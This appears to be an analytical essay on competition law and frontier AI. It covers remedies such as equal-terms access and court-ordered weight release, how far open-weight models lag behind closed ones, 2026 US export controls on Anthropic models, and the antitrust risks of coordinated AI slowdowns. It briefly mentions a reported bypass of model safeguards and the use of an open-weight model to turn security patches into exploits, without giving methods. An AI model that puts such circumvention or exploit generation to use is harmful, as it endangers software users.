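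American law gives the start-up little help. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a company with no duty to supply its rivals also has no duty to leave them a profitable margin. But in *TeliaSonera* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice allowed claims over squeezed margins even when the dominant company had no duty to supply. A European customer could also cite the Android Auto ruling, since developers build their interfaces for outsiders to use. The customer would still have to prove that the developer was dominant.

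Goldstein and Salib think the best policy for now is to do nothing, even if AI companies gained some market power. Drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, they argue that the prospect of temporary monopoly profits encourages innovation, and that price controls could eventually raise prices and make models worse. This is a good argument against industry-wide price controls, but a weaker one against stopping a developer from shutting out a particular rival, because it depends on the industry remaining fiercely competitive.

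Equal terms would be especially hard to apply to restricted models. A security company that Anthropic had refused might demand Mythos on the same terms as an approved competitor. Anthropic could answer that the company was a security risk, and under the Android Auto ruling, security can justify refusing access. A judge would have to decide whether the concern was genuine, probably on confidential evidence.

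### An order to release the weights

This order has the weakest legal basis. Courts and agencies have made companies license patents, disclose technical documentation and share data, but the orders against Bell, Xerox, Microsoft and Google did not give rivals a complete copy of the defendant's main product. The closest American request came in the Microsoft case, when several states asked the court to make Microsoft release the source code of its Internet Explorer browser under an open-source licence. The trial judge refused in 2002, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 2004.

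A court could order something narrower than public release, such as a confidential licence for one competitor. That would preserve the trade secret if the competitor kept the weights secure. Public release would destroy the secret permanently, so a defendant would have a strong argument for suspending an order to publish until its appeal was over.

The model might then stop being useful before the appeal ends. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates Claude Fable 5 to about 9 June and Fable 5.1 to about 1 September. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Even in the European WhatsApp case, which moved unusually fast, rivals waited five to seven months for free access. On that schedule, an order for Fable 5's weights would have come after two newer versions. Abbott and Marar consider lawsuits after the event adequate for abuses involving data, but when models change every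 ten to twelve weeks, the winner of such a lawsuit could be left with an outdated one. A court could order the release of future models too, but that would discourage the developer from training them.

The winner would also need hardware. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. They take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes compressed to half a byte each, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory, so it would take five of them just to hold the compressed version and twenty to hold the full one. A small company can rent that many chips, but serving millions of users would take far more, and training a successor would again involve the cost of the largest data centres.

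### Open-weight models as a substitute

Raschka uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The lag is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score to when the developer published the open-weight model's weights.

| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
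|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026. No better open-weight model appeared over the next month, so its lag behind the frontier had grown to 93 days by 3 December. It scored 337, compared with 368 for Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

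Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The gap is probably smaller on public tests because developers can train for them, deliberately or not. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

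Results also depend on the task. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of coding agents, 65.7 per cent to 58.2, according to Moonshot's figures, which 问舟 reproduces. It came first among open-weight models but only thirteenth overall in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real work sessions.

For many businesses, a model three months behind the best is good enough, just as the independents managed with film stock that was not as good as Kodak's. A company selling a cheap invoice-sorting service may never need the newest model. But a company selling the best available security research probably will, and it could lose most of its customers if its model were several months behind.

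### What could end the supply

Lumière made money on every roll of film it sold, but a developer that publishes weights lets other companies sell the same service. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. It also says closed developers could pull ahead in one area, possibly by training directly on feedback from their users. This conflicts with Goldstein and Salib's view that user data has become less important. If Interconnects is right, companies that give their models away may find it harder to keep up.

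Moonshot already keeps some control. It sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for eleven days before publishing the weights, and it could wait longer next time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page also lists the model under the company's own licence. Moonshot could set stricter terms for its next model or keep the weights to itself, much as Lumière's American agent eventually went to work for Kodak. Amazon has a different incentive because it can earn money renting out the computers that run its free model.

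Closed developers might also succeed in stopping distillation. If Anthropic's accusations are correct, some open-weight developers depend partly on the closed models they compete with, whereas Lumière did not need Kodak's film to make its own.

American regulation is another possibility, but it faces legal obstacles. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight AI. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. American law also has limited reach over a Chinese company, which could publish weights from abroad.

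If the supply did stop, outsiders could keep using the models they had already downloaded. Film producers used up their stock and had to buy more, but a downloaded model does not run out or degrade. It would gradually fall behind newer models, though nobody would have to shut down right away.

### Why released weights are harder to control

That permanence also makes publication risky. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. It cannot withdraw the model or cut off a dangerous user, and people who have the weights can train away many of the safeguards.

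In October 2026 researchers used the open-weight GLM 5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. This was possible because a fix reveals the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per attack. The developer of a closed model could at least suspend an attacker's account.

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to reduce the risk by weakening the model's ability to write working attacks (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The changes lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33.

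An order to publish a frontier model's weights would affect people outside the case in a way that opening up film cameras did not. A judge could address some of this concern by requiring access through an interface instead, but the rival would then be a customer of the developer again, and the developer could monitor and withdraw its access.

### When the government is the gatekeeper

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Khawam recounts.

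Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter followed an American company's warning about a way around the models' safeguards. The method gave access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. According to the law and policy site Just Security, the department had often used similar private letters to control semiconductor exports to China.

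Using one against access to an AI model was new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export if the software stayed where it was. Mayer Brown also notes that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power already.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Its argument about the department's authority looks serious, but the case would have been hard to win. The 2018 export-control statute exempts the department's decisions from the usual judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials clearly exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

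The controls ended through negotiation. On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5. In its letter, it said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The department dropped the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic accepted security commitments, and access began to return the next day, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

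A quick court victory over the government could have achieved more here than a victory over a developer in any antitrust case. Anthropic had the models running and wanted to sell access. The only obstacle was legal, so customers could have returned as soon as a judge removed it.

OpenAI was affected too. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release about two weeks later. The system is officially voluntary, and the president's June order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, argues that companies could hardly feel free to refuse after what happened to Anthropic.

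The government has not published the framework it now uses, and it is unclear which models the framework covers (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare, October 2026). Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer suspects that the June order was partly retaliation against Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. Mayer Brown, however, thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern.

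Antitrust law offers little help if a company persuades the government to restrict its rival. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally protected genuine lobbying from antitrust liability, even when the aim is to harm a competitor. A company in Anthropic's position would instead have to challenge the government's decision.

### Safety and self-interest

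In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow the pace of frontier AI and asked for antitrust permission to coordinate. OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call to slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a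 ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The suspicion is reasonable, but the danger may still be real. Nitrate film was a fire hazard, and Newark's fire rule also kept most independents' films out of the city's theatres. A restriction can protect both the public and an established company, so the company's motives are a poor guide to whether the restriction is justified.

A restriction is easier to defend if it applies to every model above the same level of ability, including the leaders' own, than if it favours particular companies. It also matters who grants access. Anthropic gives up some sales by restricting Mythos, which suggests that its concern is at least partly genuine, but it also chooses which security companies get the stronger tool. An independent body could approve applicants without a commercial interest in the decision.

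### Could rivals agree on capability limits?

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

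The Sherman Act automatically bars some agreements, such as price fixing between competitors. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. A discussion in Lawfare treats a coordinated pause between frontier developers as a hard case. The developers would be agreeing to hold back on quality, the main thing they compete on.

Their good intentions would not be a defense. In the 1915 ruling against the Trust, the court assumed that its members had meant well and still found their combination illegal. The Supreme Court also rejected a public-safety defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that a defendant could not justify a restraint by arguing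 that competition itself was unsafe.

Regulators have also acted against companies that agreed to hold back technology. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government suit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology. Regulators in both cases treated an agreement to limit technical progress as a matter for competition law, although those agreements made cars dirtier and a limit on AI would aim to make products safer.

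Developers could probably share safety research and agree on common tests while each decided for itself when to release a model. Agreeing to a binding ceiling would be riskier. If the members also persuaded chip or cloud companies not to supply anyone outside the agreement, they would be controlling outsiders through their suppliers, as the Trust did.

The choice of measure could also matter, because a court would ask whether the limit matched the danger. On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. If he is right, a limit based on perplexity might restrict harmless models and allow dangerous ones, which would make the agreement harder to defend.

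AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies agreed to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will need evidence of an actual agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, and one chief executive's public support for another's proposal may not be either.

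### Proposed exemptions

The companies want a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff, introduced in July 2026, would create only a narrow exemption for AI developers sharing information about threats, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department can already review a planned agreement and say whether it intends to sue. One expert cited *Professional Engineers* as a reason not to let agencies trade competition against safety at all. Another wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the main developers had shown they would not put safety first on their own. The Chamber is a business lobby and the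 panel was small and anonymous, so its answers are better evidence of the range of legal opinion than of how common each view is.

One panelist warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) is an example. Makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to vote against plastic conduit at a fire-safety association's meeting, and the proposal to approve it failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws applied, even though many governments adopted the association's code as law.

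The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to work together than the debate suggests. For instance, a 1984 law, which Congress later extended, requires courts to judge registered research ventures under the rule of reason and limits the damages those ventures may have to pay. The law could help developers study safety together, but it generally does not protect promises to stay out of other research, so it would probably not cover an agreement to pause.

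Constantin notes that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for a waiver. Since 2004, they have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for the exception in EU competition law. The exception covers agreements that promote technical progress and share the benefits with consumers, provided that the restrictions are indispensable and leave enough competition. The Commission can give informal guidance, but it would not bind a court.

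Even a broad American exemption would not bind companies that refused to join. If the leading developers paused for three months and Moonshot did not, Moonshot could close most of the gap that Raschka measured. The leaders therefore have safety and commercial reasons to want the same limit on everyone, which only governments could impose.
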